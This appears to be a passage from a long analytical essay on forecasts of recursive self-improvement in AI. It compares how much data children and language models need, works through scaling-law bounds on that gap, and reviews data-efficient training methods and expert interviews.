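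Selection alone could produce much of this divide. If believers move to companies and doubters stay at universities, the two groups will disagree even if company staff have seen nothing that academics haven't. Company staff do often use new models before release, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop in July 2025. This early access makes them better judges of what AI can do now, but it doesn't show whether the gains will compound. The four former company researchers have seen the inside of a lab and may have less reason to promote it. Their views on the path were mixed, which suggests that inside experience does not always produce confidence, but four people are too few to support a broader conclusion.

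### What 25 interviews can show

Field and colleagues did not pick their participants at random, and people who write papers or attend workshops about self-improving AI are more likely than most to think it possible. The near-agreement that it is possible is therefore weak evidence of what the whole field thinks. Even in a random sample, 16 out of 25 would be compatible with anything from about 45% to 83% of all researchers.

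The sample is too small to show how common each argument is, but the interviews probably contain most of the common ones. If 10% of researchers would raise an objection, the chance that nobody in a random sample of 25 raises it is only 0.9<sup>25</sup>, or about 7%. Field also asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them.

### Two earlier sets of interviews

Two earlier studies asked narrower questions, and the main obstacle researchers named depended on the scenario they were asked to imagine. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers how far AI would automate their own work over the next five years. They mostly talked about what AI could not yet do, such as work reliably, plan open-ended projects and come up with something new. All eight expected automation to come mainly in engineering tasks like coding and debugging.

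Owen's participants disagreed about how much of their work AI would automate. Two expected AI to write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could automate half or more of their work. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Two years later, AI writes most of the code at the leading companies, so the two optimists look closer to the truth about engineering. Participants also described coming up with hypotheses as crucial but quick, so AI could save most of their working hours and still leave them with the part they considered hardest to automate.

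In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that each employee had been replaced by 30 AI copies thinking 30 times faster, giving 900 times as much labour. The copies had their own compute, and the compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. With that much labour, most of the five said, the main bottleneck would be the time and compute that experiments take. They thought AI progress would be roughly 2 to 20 times faster, with what one called "very wide bars".

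| Researcher | Estimate for a shorter period | Estimate for a longer period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 years | 30 years in 10 years |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | – |
| 3 | – | 60 years in 3 years |
| 4 | 3 years in about 4 months | 10 years in 3–4 years |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 year | 10 years in 1–2 years |

Three years of progress would take less than two months at 20 times the normal speed, which is clearly an intelligence explosion, but 18 months at twice the normal speed, which is not. Researchers 4 and 5 also disagreed about how the pace would change. Researcher 4 expected progress to be ten times faster at first and then slow down, while Researcher 5 expected it to be three times faster at first and then speed up.

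These numbers don't directly measure recursive self-improvement, because the copies in the scenario are only as skilled as the people they replace. If the copies built better researchers, progress could be faster than estimated. Leibowich and colleagues found all five interviewees through their professional networks, and consider them most representative of researchers who already expect fairly quick progress.

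### Facts, definitions and evidence

Part of the disagreement is about facts. Researchers don't know whether the ability to have original ideas will emerge gradually as models improve or will need a breakthrough. They also don't know how well AI will judge ideas, or how much a huge AI workforce could learn from a limited number of experiments.

At the July 2025 workshop, sample efficiency mattered mainly to another factual question, whether an AI that can do AI research would also be good at biology, manufacturing or persuasion. Toner and colleagues explain that an AI that needs little data to learn a new task could move into such fields quickly. One that needs a lot could transform AI companies well before it had much effect elsewhere. Slow learning could therefore delay AI's effects on the wider world without stopping AI from improving itself.

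Other disagreements come from definitions. Cunningham (2026) collected terms from more than two dozen publications in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* and found that most never caught on beyond the publication that coined them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses "recursive self-improvement" both for an AI that designs its successor on its own and for a compounding rise in the productivity of AI labs. Suppose AI makes research three times faster and the gains keep compounding, but people still choose what to work on. This case fits only Clark's broader meaning, so two people could expect the same future and still disagree about whether AI will recursively improve itself.

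Field's interviews had a similar problem. Field and colleagues defined automated AI research as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models, which is much easier to achieve than replacing every researcher, but their definition of an intelligence explosion required a process that eventually no longer needs people. In a later article, Field concludes that participants accepted the "self-improvement" part but disagreed about the "recursive" part, meaning whether improvements would build on one another and how soon.

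Researchers also disagree about what would count as evidence. When AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics may see a lack of general intelligence, while people who expect rapid progress may see bad software tools that companies will soon fix. When AI automates more research tasks, people who expect rapid progress see a feedback loop getting stronger, while sceptics see AI finishing the easy tasks before progress stalls. Toner and colleagues therefore doubt that new data will settle the dispute in advance. In the pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, experts thought AI progress would probably become three times faster if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters were much more sceptical, even under the same assumption.

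Benchmark scores are also hard to interpret. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* brings together forecasters who expect very fast progress and researchers who expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. Both groups accept that high scores overstate how useful AI is in real work, but they disagree about how much.

It helps when sceptics say in advance what would change their minds. AI has already reached some of the milestones that Field's participants named, such as top scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but a mathematics contest doesn't test whether AI can choose good research ideas. One researcher at a large technology company might agree that an intelligence explosion was getting closer if models got better at evaluating research ideas, especially in a field whose papers they had not trained on.

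## Comparing how much data people and AI systems need

Slow learning hardly came up in Field's interviews, but some writers consider it the biggest difference between people and today's AI. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares the language a person takes in while growing up with the data that companies use to train their best models, and puts the difference at "close to a million fold".

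### Working out the ratio

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day until the age of 18 would take in

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

At about 1.3 tokens per word, the rate used in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), that makes some 270 million tokens. Patel's round figure is 200 million, which is reasonable because small children sleep far more than eight hours a day. For the leading models, Patel gives a range from tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens:

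10 trillion ÷ 200 million = 50,000

100 trillion ÷ 200 million = 500,000

A ratio of a million would take 200 trillion tokens, so "close to a million" is at the top of the range.

The human figure is uncertain too. The psychologist Michael Frank roughly estimated its range in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023). Some children hear about a million words a month, and a keen reader adds perhaps 10 million a year from books. Together, that makes up to 400 million words by the age of 20. Children who hear little speech may get only 100,000 words a month, or about 30 million by the same age.

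| Person | Language taken in | Ratio to 10 trillion tokens | Ratio to 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen reader aged 20 (Frank's upper limit) | 520 million tokens | 19,000 | 190,000 |
| Typical 18-year-old (Patel) | 200 million tokens | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 20-year-old who heard little speech (Frank's lower limit) | 39 million tokens | 260,000 | 2.6 million |

In 2023 Frank estimated a smaller gap, between 1,000 and 100,000 times, because models were then trained on less data. The gap has grown since because companies use more training data, not because models have become worse at learning.

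These ratios don't measure sample efficiency, because the person and the model don't end up with the same skills. A leading model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry, and no 18-year-old can do all that. *Reading Without a Reader* comes closer to comparing people and models on the same skill. Two small models trained on 300 billion tokens scored 74% and 81% at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, where guessing would give 50%. Their training data was over 2,000 times the roughly 100 million words that a child has met by 13, and children largely have this skill when they start school.

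Researchers can also hold the amount of data fixed. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the BabyLM Challenge, in which entrants train models on less than 100 million words, or less than 10 million. Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on human amounts of text could at best produce incoherent sentences and could not pick up new tasks from a prompt. By contrast, even a child who has heard little speech can learn the rules of a new board game.

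### Children speed up

A single ratio leaves out how learning changes with age. For *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), Frank analysed word checklists that parents had filled in for 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old. In the model that fitted best, the odds that a child says a particular word grow as a power of the child's age *t*:

odds ∝ *t*<sup>κ</sup>

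If a child learned the same amount from every hour of speech, κ would be 1. Frank's estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. A child's age rises by a factor of 1.2 between 20 and 24 months. The odds would rise by the same factor if κ were 1, but with κ = 10.6 they rise by 1.2<sup>10.6</sup>, or almost sevenfold. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can learn "ibex" in one trip to the zoo.

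Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ was about 1, so their learning did not speed up.

Part of the children's acceleration may come from a maturing brain, and part from using words they already know to work out new ones. Frank's data can't separate the two, and parents' reports also reflect how well a child can pronounce things. But if the second explanation is even partly right, some of an older child's efficiency comes from earlier learning, and comparing that child with a network that starts from nothing would be misleading.

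In driving, the gap between people and AI depends heavily on when we start counting a person's experience. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Tesla's customers have driven some 10 billion miles using its driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or nearly 17 million times as much. But the teenager has also spent 16 years watching things move and guessing what other people will do. Counting those 90,000 or so waking hours reduces the ratio to about 3,700, which fits Patel's estimate of at least three to four orders of magnitude. Both ratios are rough, since Tesla doesn't train on every mile.

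### Evolution as earlier training

If childhood counts as training, perhaps evolution should count too. On this view, a newborn is like a model that has already finished pre-training, so counting only what the child sees after birth is unfair.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of such training. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter carries two bits:

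3 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 2 bits = 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits = 750 megabytes

Patel supposes that a leading model has about 5 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 10 terabytes. That is over 13,000 times as much as the genome takes up at two bits per letter (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a whole byte per letter), and the genome also has to describe the rest of the body. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good targets for the brain to learn towards. The connections that store knowledge then form during life.

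This is a convincing reply to the idea that people inherit their knowledge ready-made. People could still inherit a few assumptions that take little space and save a lot of data, such as an expectation that objects continue to exist when out of sight. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks such assumptions matter more for some skills than others. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that evolution may well explain why people learn to see and move so easily, since their ancestors needed those skills for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Sutskever takes this as a sign that people "might have just better machine learning, period". That conclusion isn't certain, because mathematics may draw on older abilities such as spatial reasoning and language.

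If people need less data because evolution produced a better way to learn, AI developers would still have to find something comparable to close the gap.

### What the senses add

A child also sees, hears and touches things, and none of that is in the 200 million tokens. Patel estimates that including it would raise the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the person takes in 10 to 100 billion tokens and the model 10 to 100 trillion, the ratio falls to between 100 and 10,000.

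The gap can shrink further if visual input is counted. The retina sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second. Over the 200 million seconds that a 12-year-old has been awake, that adds up to 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or 250 terabytes. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, stored at two bytes each, takes up 80 terabytes. By this measure the child has received more data than the model. Most of the child's data is repetitive, since a wall looks much the same from one second to the next, but nobody has a good way to adjust for that.

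Patel answers that people who are blind or deaf from birth are just as intelligent as everyone else, so the billions of extra tokens can't be what makes people smart. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading may also take in much less language than the 200 million tokens. Patel's point is good evidence that people don't need the huge stream of visual data, but weaker evidence about the senses in general, because a blind child still hears, touches, moves around and finds out what happens after every action. A full comparison would also have to include the images that leading models train on in the models' total.

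*The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) warns that even comparing tokens with words may mislead, because people encounter language in a rich context and text models don't. A word a parent says while pointing at a dog carries more information than the same word in a text file.

### What people know before they start

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much people rely on what they already know. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, fetches a key and reaches a door. They then made versions that looked different but had the same layout and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

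| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
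| All object cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

With all the cues hidden, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. If the people who gave up were doing worst, 20 minutes underestimates how long people need to finish.

Familiar cues therefore made people at least 11 times faster, which is a large effect but far smaller than a ratio of 50,000. Dubey and colleagues also ran a smaller game that a reinforcement learning program could solve. People needed about 3,000 key presses with normal pictures and 6,500 with meaningless ones, while the program needed about 4 million either way. Hiding the cues therefore cut the ratio between the program and people from about 1,300 to about 600.

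The experiment can't show how much of that remaining difference comes from a better learning algorithm, because people still had a lot of useful knowledge even in the hardest version. They knew that things fall, that the left arrow key usually moves a character left, and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they themselves struggled to finish the game, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

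Patel also replies that models still need a lot of data after pre-training, when they already know a great deal. Someone who has been to school doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. But AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples and marking schemes for a single skill, and in reinforcement learning a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. This is harder to explain away than the trillions of tokens in pre-training. Still, companies may buy more data than a model needs. If a company can sell a skill to millions of customers, it makes sense to pay for extra examples that make the model slightly more reliable.

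### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning allows a comparison in which a person and a model both start with what they already know. Each faces something new, and the comparison counts only their experience with it.

In ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, the player sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of possible actions, but no rules and no goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, counts how many moves a player needs the first time it plays each game and compares that with people who are also playing for the first time. *Schema* (2026) describes the penalty for extra moves as quadratic, so a model that takes twice as many moves as people earns a quarter of the points for that level.

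*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best official score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% by July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7%. A model could get that score by finishing every level with about 26% more moves than people, or by playing some games perfectly and failing at others. EconoTimes (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the game).

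Early ARC-AGI-3 scores understated how well models could learn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Zeng and colleagues had Claude models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. This raised the score on the 25 public games to about 99% without changing the models' parameters. Part of the difficulty was seeing the grid. When *DiG-bench* (2026) recast five of the games as text, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed a median of 24 steps per level, and people needed 23.

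On short, unfamiliar games, the best models now learn from about as little experience as people do. This may be a fairer comparison than one that includes a model's training data, because we don't count an adult's childhood when measuring how quickly they learn a card game. Learning such a game is also close to what an AI system does in research when it reads the result of one experiment and chooses the next.

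But models generally acquire in-context learning only after far more text than a child hears, and what they learn in context doesn't last. They also use a lot of computation per move. GPT-6 Astra's run with the standard harness cost $26,000, or about $470 per game if it covered all 55 games in the official test set. And a game takes much less time than learning a job. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* calls "sample efficiency" a crude label for a mix of abilities, and asks whether learning to drive, solving a puzzle from two examples and settling into a new job are really the same skill. If they aren't, a model could match people at one and remain far behind at the others.

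### Opposite forecasts from the same gap

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, sees the human brain as proof that a much better learning algorithm exists. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), a case for a sudden takeoff, Byrnes points out that one brain design, described by a small genome, was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets. A person can also learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, without anyone running a research project first. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack and that someone will eventually find.

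Takeoff could then be fast even without recursive self-improvement. Byrnes guesses that a human-level system of this kind could train from scratch on a single gaming graphics card, and that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. The hardware guess rests mainly on Byrnes's views of what the brain computes. It doesn't follow from the data gap, since a learner that needs little data may still need a lot of computation.

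In the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1*, one critic replied that weaker versions of the new algorithm would come first, and that companies would run them on huge clusters and combine them with language models. The critic therefore expected a less efficient version to be automating much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on one graphics card. They also estimated that Go programs needed 30 to 300 times more compute to get from skilled human play to far beyond the best players. Byrnes answered that an early version might do nothing impressive until its last essential part was in place. The brain is evidence that a better algorithm is possible, but not of the order in which people would discover its parts, so it can't settle this disagreement.

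Yarrow Bouchard starts from the same gap and expects almost the opposite. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), Bouchard argues that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly, and puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000. Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. By Bouchard's count, it practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have 23 years of practice, about 2,600 times less. DeepMind's published training speeds imply roughly 13,300 years, which lowers the ratio to about 580. The gap is still large, but the comparison has the same flaw as the driving example, because AlphaStar knew nothing about the world before it saw the game.

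In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025), Bouchard lists data efficiency as one of six problems that need basic research, and says nobody can predict when they will be solved. That justifies uncertainty, but not odds of 1 in 1,000, which require confidence that no solution will come soon.

Some of Bouchard's evidence is also out of date. Bouchard wrote that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific field, and that a system unable to adapt from a small amount of data could not do research. GPT-5.6 Sol has since proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematical problem, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores show models adapting to new games in close to the number of moves human players need.

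Both forecasts assume that current methods lack something fundamental. Byrnes expects the missing piece to be compact and powerful, while Bouchard stresses that nobody knows how to find it. We can estimate how much data a better algorithm could save from the gap between what people and AI systems need, but not how hard that algorithm will be to find.

Other researchers argue that most of the gap comes from comparing experienced people with untrained networks, and text with everything a person sees and hears over a lifetime. The brain also has 100 trillion or more connections, far more than any current model has parameters, and larger networks need less data (how much less is disputed). These researchers think developers can close most of the remaining gap with known kinds of methods, such as letting a model practise inside its own simulation of the world. But many of these methods save data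 by using more computation, so learning would improve step by step, at a pace that depends on the supply of chips.

This third position is persuasive about the headline ratios but less so about the large amount of practice that already capable models need for each new skill. Its supporters have also not yet shown that their remedies work together in a general-purpose system.

According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and leave the sample efficiency problem to the automated researchers. Those researchers would have to discover a better way to learn while still being inefficient learners themselves. Inefficient learners can make discoveries, since a model that needed trillions of tokens to learn mathematics has already proved a theorem that people could not. But a proof can be checked without training a model, whereas a new learning algorithm has to be tested in experiments.

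## How far larger models and better training can reduce the data needed

By Patel's figures, the brain has about 20 times as many connections as a leading model has parameters, so size might explain part of the gap between people and AI systems. Researchers can estimate how much size explains by using scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data.

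### What unlimited size could save

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known scaling law to more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. People call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team then trained to test it:

*L* = *L*<sub>0</sub> + *P*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup> + *Q*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>

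Here *L* is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. *N* and *D* are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. *L*<sub>0</sub> is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is from its limited data. The other letters are constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fit to their results, finding *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

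Because the terms simply add up, a bigger model can make up for missing data, but only until its own term has shrunk to nothing. To see how much data that saves, start with a compute-optimal model, which has the lowest loss possible for its training compute. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so with a fixed budget, a model with 1% more parameters has to make do with about 1% less data. At the best split, that exchange no longer helps in either direction, which means that

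*aP*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup> = *bQ*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>

The size term is therefore *b*/*a* times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + *b*/*a*) × *Q*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>.

Now let the model grow without limit. The size term vanishes, so the data term can rise to that whole amount without making the loss any worse. If *D*′ is the smaller amount of data that the infinite model needs, then

*Q*/*D*′<sup>*b*</sup> = (1 + *b*/*a*) × *Q*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>

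*D*/*D*′ = (1 + *b*/*a*)<sup>1/*b*</sup> = (1 + 0.28/0.34)<sup>1/0.28</sup> ≈ 8.5

Even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by a factor of only 8.5. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel rounds this to about ten and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

The original constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the coloured dots in one of Hoffmann's charts and fitted the law again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the predictions noticeably worse. Their own values are *a* = 0.3478 and *b* = 0.3658. These imply that a compute-optimal model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is what Hoffmann and colleagues actually used for Chinchilla,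 while the original constants imply about 70. With the corrected values, the most that size can save falls a little:

(1 + 0.3658/0.3478)<sup>1/0.3658</sup> ≈ 7.1

The same formula gives the saving for models of finite size. The last column of this table is the growth in parameters divided by the saving in data.

| Parameters, compared with the compute-optimal model | Data needed for the same loss | Training compute |
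|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 1.7 times less | 1.1 times as much |
| 10 times | 3.5 times less | 2.9 times |
| 20 times | 4.1 times less | 4.8 times |
| 100 times | 5.3 times less | 19 times |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 times less | 160 times |
| Unlimited | 7.1 times less | Unlimited |

Nobody knows how many parameters one connection in the brain is equivalent to. If it is one, a model as large as the brain would need about four times less data, which is very little compared with the 50,000-fold gap.

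The saving also depends on the starting point. Companies train some small models on as many as 2,000 tokens per parameter, 100 times the compute-optimal ratio, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. For these models, unlimited size could reduce the data needed by a factor of about 160. Returning to a compute-optimal model would give a factor of 23, and going beyond it would give the remaining factor of 7. Patel estimates that companies train leading models with about 5 trillion parameters on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. At 100 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, unlimited size could save at most a factor of about 7. At 500 trillion, or 100 per parameter, it could save a factor of about 18, still far too little to close the gap.

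Patel also writes that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. That is true of the constants researchers have measured, but not of every constant the law allows. When *a* and *b* are equal, the bound is 2<sup>1/*b*</sup>, which would be about 1,000 if both were 0.1 and 50,000 if both were 0.064.

### When data is scarce

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models trained on almost every token only once. The law has held up well for dividing a compute budget between model size and data, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original advice under various changes to the analysis. But the bound concerns models far too large for their data, and the law is less accurate for those.

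Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that removing data raises the loss of larger models more than that of smaller ones. They trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on between 100 million and 400 million different tokens. Each model could go through its data many times, and the team tuned the training settings for each combination. According to the formula that best fits the results, going from 400 million tokens to 100 million adds about 0.26 to the loss of the smallest model and 0.44 to that of the largest. If the terms simply added up, the two increases would be equal. They differ because a small model can't learn everything in the larger dataset anyway, so removing data affects it less.

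Xu and colleagues call their alternative SoftQ. It puts both shortages inside one bracket:

*L* = *L*<sub>0</sub> + (*P*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup> + *Q*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>)<sup>*k*</sup>

*D* now counts only unique tokens, and *k* is about 0.18. In SoftQ, *b* and *k* are calculated from *a* and one other fitted number, so it has no more free constants than the Chinchilla law. SoftQ is based on the idea that a model learns many separate skills, and that either parameters or data can limit how many. When data is the tighter limit, extra parameters add few skills. Xu and colleagues fitted both laws to the runs with up to 300 million tokens and predicted the loss at 400 million. SoftQ was typically off by 0.006 and the Chinchilla law by 0.031.

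The derivation above still works for this law. Two models have the same loss whenever their brackets are equal, so *k* drops out and the bound is again (1 + *b*/*a*)<sup>1/*b*</sup>. But the exponents inside the bracket are now much larger, about 0.80 and 0.70, so the bound falls to 2.5. This assumes every model goes through its data the same number of times, which was not quite true in the experiments.

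Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a paper from Meta, fitted a similar law to much larger training runs, some with more than 10 billion parameters. It also predicted the largest runs better than the Chinchilla law did, although on one of their two collections the improvement was small. The bound comes out quite differently for the two collections:

| Law and training runs | *a* | *b* | Most data that size could save |
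|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original fit | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected fit | 0.35 | 0.37 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, Meta's own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |
| Xu and colleagues, own runs | 0.80 | 0.70 | 2.5 times |
| Xu and colleagues, another team's runs | 1.45 | 0.91 | 1.7 times |

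So putting both terms in one bracket doesn't always lower the bound, and the exact number is very uncertain. But all six are below ten, which supports Patel's conclusion about size.

These laws all describe models trained in roughly the usual way. The speculative essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that enormous networks would learn much more like people if they were trained on small, varied datasets with unusually large adjustments at each step. It suggests trying this on models with trillions of parameters. If it worked, the bounds above would not apply.

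### Getting more out of the same text

A better training method can change the constants themselves. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a language model can get from just 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute.

They first tried the obvious approach of training a bigger model on more passes through the text. Past a certain point, this made the results worse, because the models began to memorise the text instead of learning patterns that also apply to new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

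The first remedy was stronger weight decay, which pulls the model's parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value. With stronger weight decay, larger models again did better than smaller ones. The second remedy was to train several models separately and average their predictions. Each model starts from different random numbers and is trained on the text in a different order, so it learns somewhat different patterns.

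To turn these improvements into data, Kim and colleagues worked out how many tokens the ordinary approach would need to reach the same loss:

| Method | Data saved, best models trained | Data saved, projected limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 2.09 times | 2.29 times |
| Strong weight decay and averaging | 3.75 times | 5.17 times |

The 5.17 figure in the paper's summary is the team's estimate for infinitely many infinitely large models. They fitted a curve for each of several model sizes, extended each curve to its limit, and then extended a second curve through those limits. The 3.75 figure is safer because it comes from five real models with 1.4 billion parameters each. The saving stayed about as large in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens. It is unknown whether it would hold at the scale of leading models, which use thousands of times more data.

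The paper's other headline is a saving of 17.5 times on mathematics. Here Kim and colleagues took a finished model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on mathematical text. An average of eight models that had used 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model that had used 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. But the comparison favours the smaller dataset. The model with 73 billion tokens used the settings from an earlier paper, and those settings were poor, at least for the smaller dataset:

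| Training on 4 billion tokens | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 30.6% |
| Smaller batches (fewer examples per adjustment) | 34.5% |
| Also repeating the data | 35.8% |
| Also averaging eight models | 40.6% |

About half of the ten-point gain comes from better settings and repetition. If better settings would also have helped the model trained on 73 billion tokens, the true saving is smaller than 17.5-fold.

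Another approach is to have a model write more text. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, searched a dataset for pairs of documents on related subjects, such as a scientific paper and a program that implements it. They trained a model to write the second document in each pair from the first. Then they gave it documents from the same dataset and added what it wrote to the training data. No stronger model helped, so any gain had to come from connections between documents that ordinary training had missed.

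They tested this by training versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens each. One version read 10 billion tokens of real text 20 times and averaged 47.7% on six sets of questions. A version that also read 75 billion synthetic tokens scored 2.3 points higher, and one that read 200 billion different tokens of real text scored 5.5 points higher. Synthetic text therefore gave 42% of the benefit of 20 times as much real text.

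This doesn't mean that it was worth 42% of the extra text. Scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the amount of data, and on that assumption the synthetic text was worth about

20<sup>0.42</sup> ≈ 3.5

times as much real data. In a second test with five times as much of everything except synthetic text, the share was 48%. However, the comparison model had less than ten times as much real text in this test, because the team ran out, and by the same calculation the synthetic text was worth a factor of about 3. Gains in predicting ordinary web text held up less well. In the small test, synthetic text gave about half the benefit of real text, and in the large one only about a sixth. The synthetic documents also contained more factual errors, with mistakes in 9% to 15% of them, compared with 2% of the real ones.

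### Practising in the imagination

In games and robotics, an AI system can reduce the real experience it needs by learning to predict what its actions will do. It can then practise using those predictions, as a chess player can try out moves in their head.

*EfficientZero V2* (2024) describes a program that does this. It learns a model of the game from what happens on screen, uses that model to look ahead before each move, and goes back over old experience to learn more from it as its understanding improves. In a standard test with 26 Atari games, it could take 100,000 actions in each game, or about two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its median was 1.29 and its mean 2.43. (By comparison, the reinforcement learning program in Dubey's experiment needed about 4 million key presses to learn one simple game, though a different one.)

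Results varied widely between games, which the mean doesn't show. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games, some by a wide margin. In Crazy Climber, it scored 112,000 points to the human's 36,000, but in Private Eye it scored 100 to the human's roughly 70,000. It tends to do well in games that reward quick reactions and give points often. It does badly when points are rare and the player has to explore, where a person's knowledge of doors, keys and clues is most useful. The method can therefore learn some games from very little data, but it doesn't replace that knowledge.

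Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) learned Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, including their mouse movements and key presses, without playing the game itself. It learned to simulate the game from the recordings, then practised inside the simulation. Getting diamonds takes a sequence of thousands of actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first program to learn to do it from recordings alone. It also did much better than earlier programs that had used 100 times as much data. When the researchers included the mouse and keyboard records for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, Dreamer 4 still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions. This is encouraging for robotics, because videos without such records are much easier to find.

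Even so, 2,500 hours is about five months of playing 16 hours a day. Each program also learned only one small world. Nobody has yet built a simulation broad enough for a language model to practise office work or biology, although companies simulate narrower things, such as conversations with customers.

Whether simulated practice should count as data depends on why we are counting. Suppose a chess program plays 100 real games and simulates 40 million more. If real games are expensive, simulating most of them saves almost all of the money. But the simulated games should count when we compare the program with a person who gets good after a few thousand games, because the person didn't imagine anywhere near 40 million games.

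### Why the gains don't multiply

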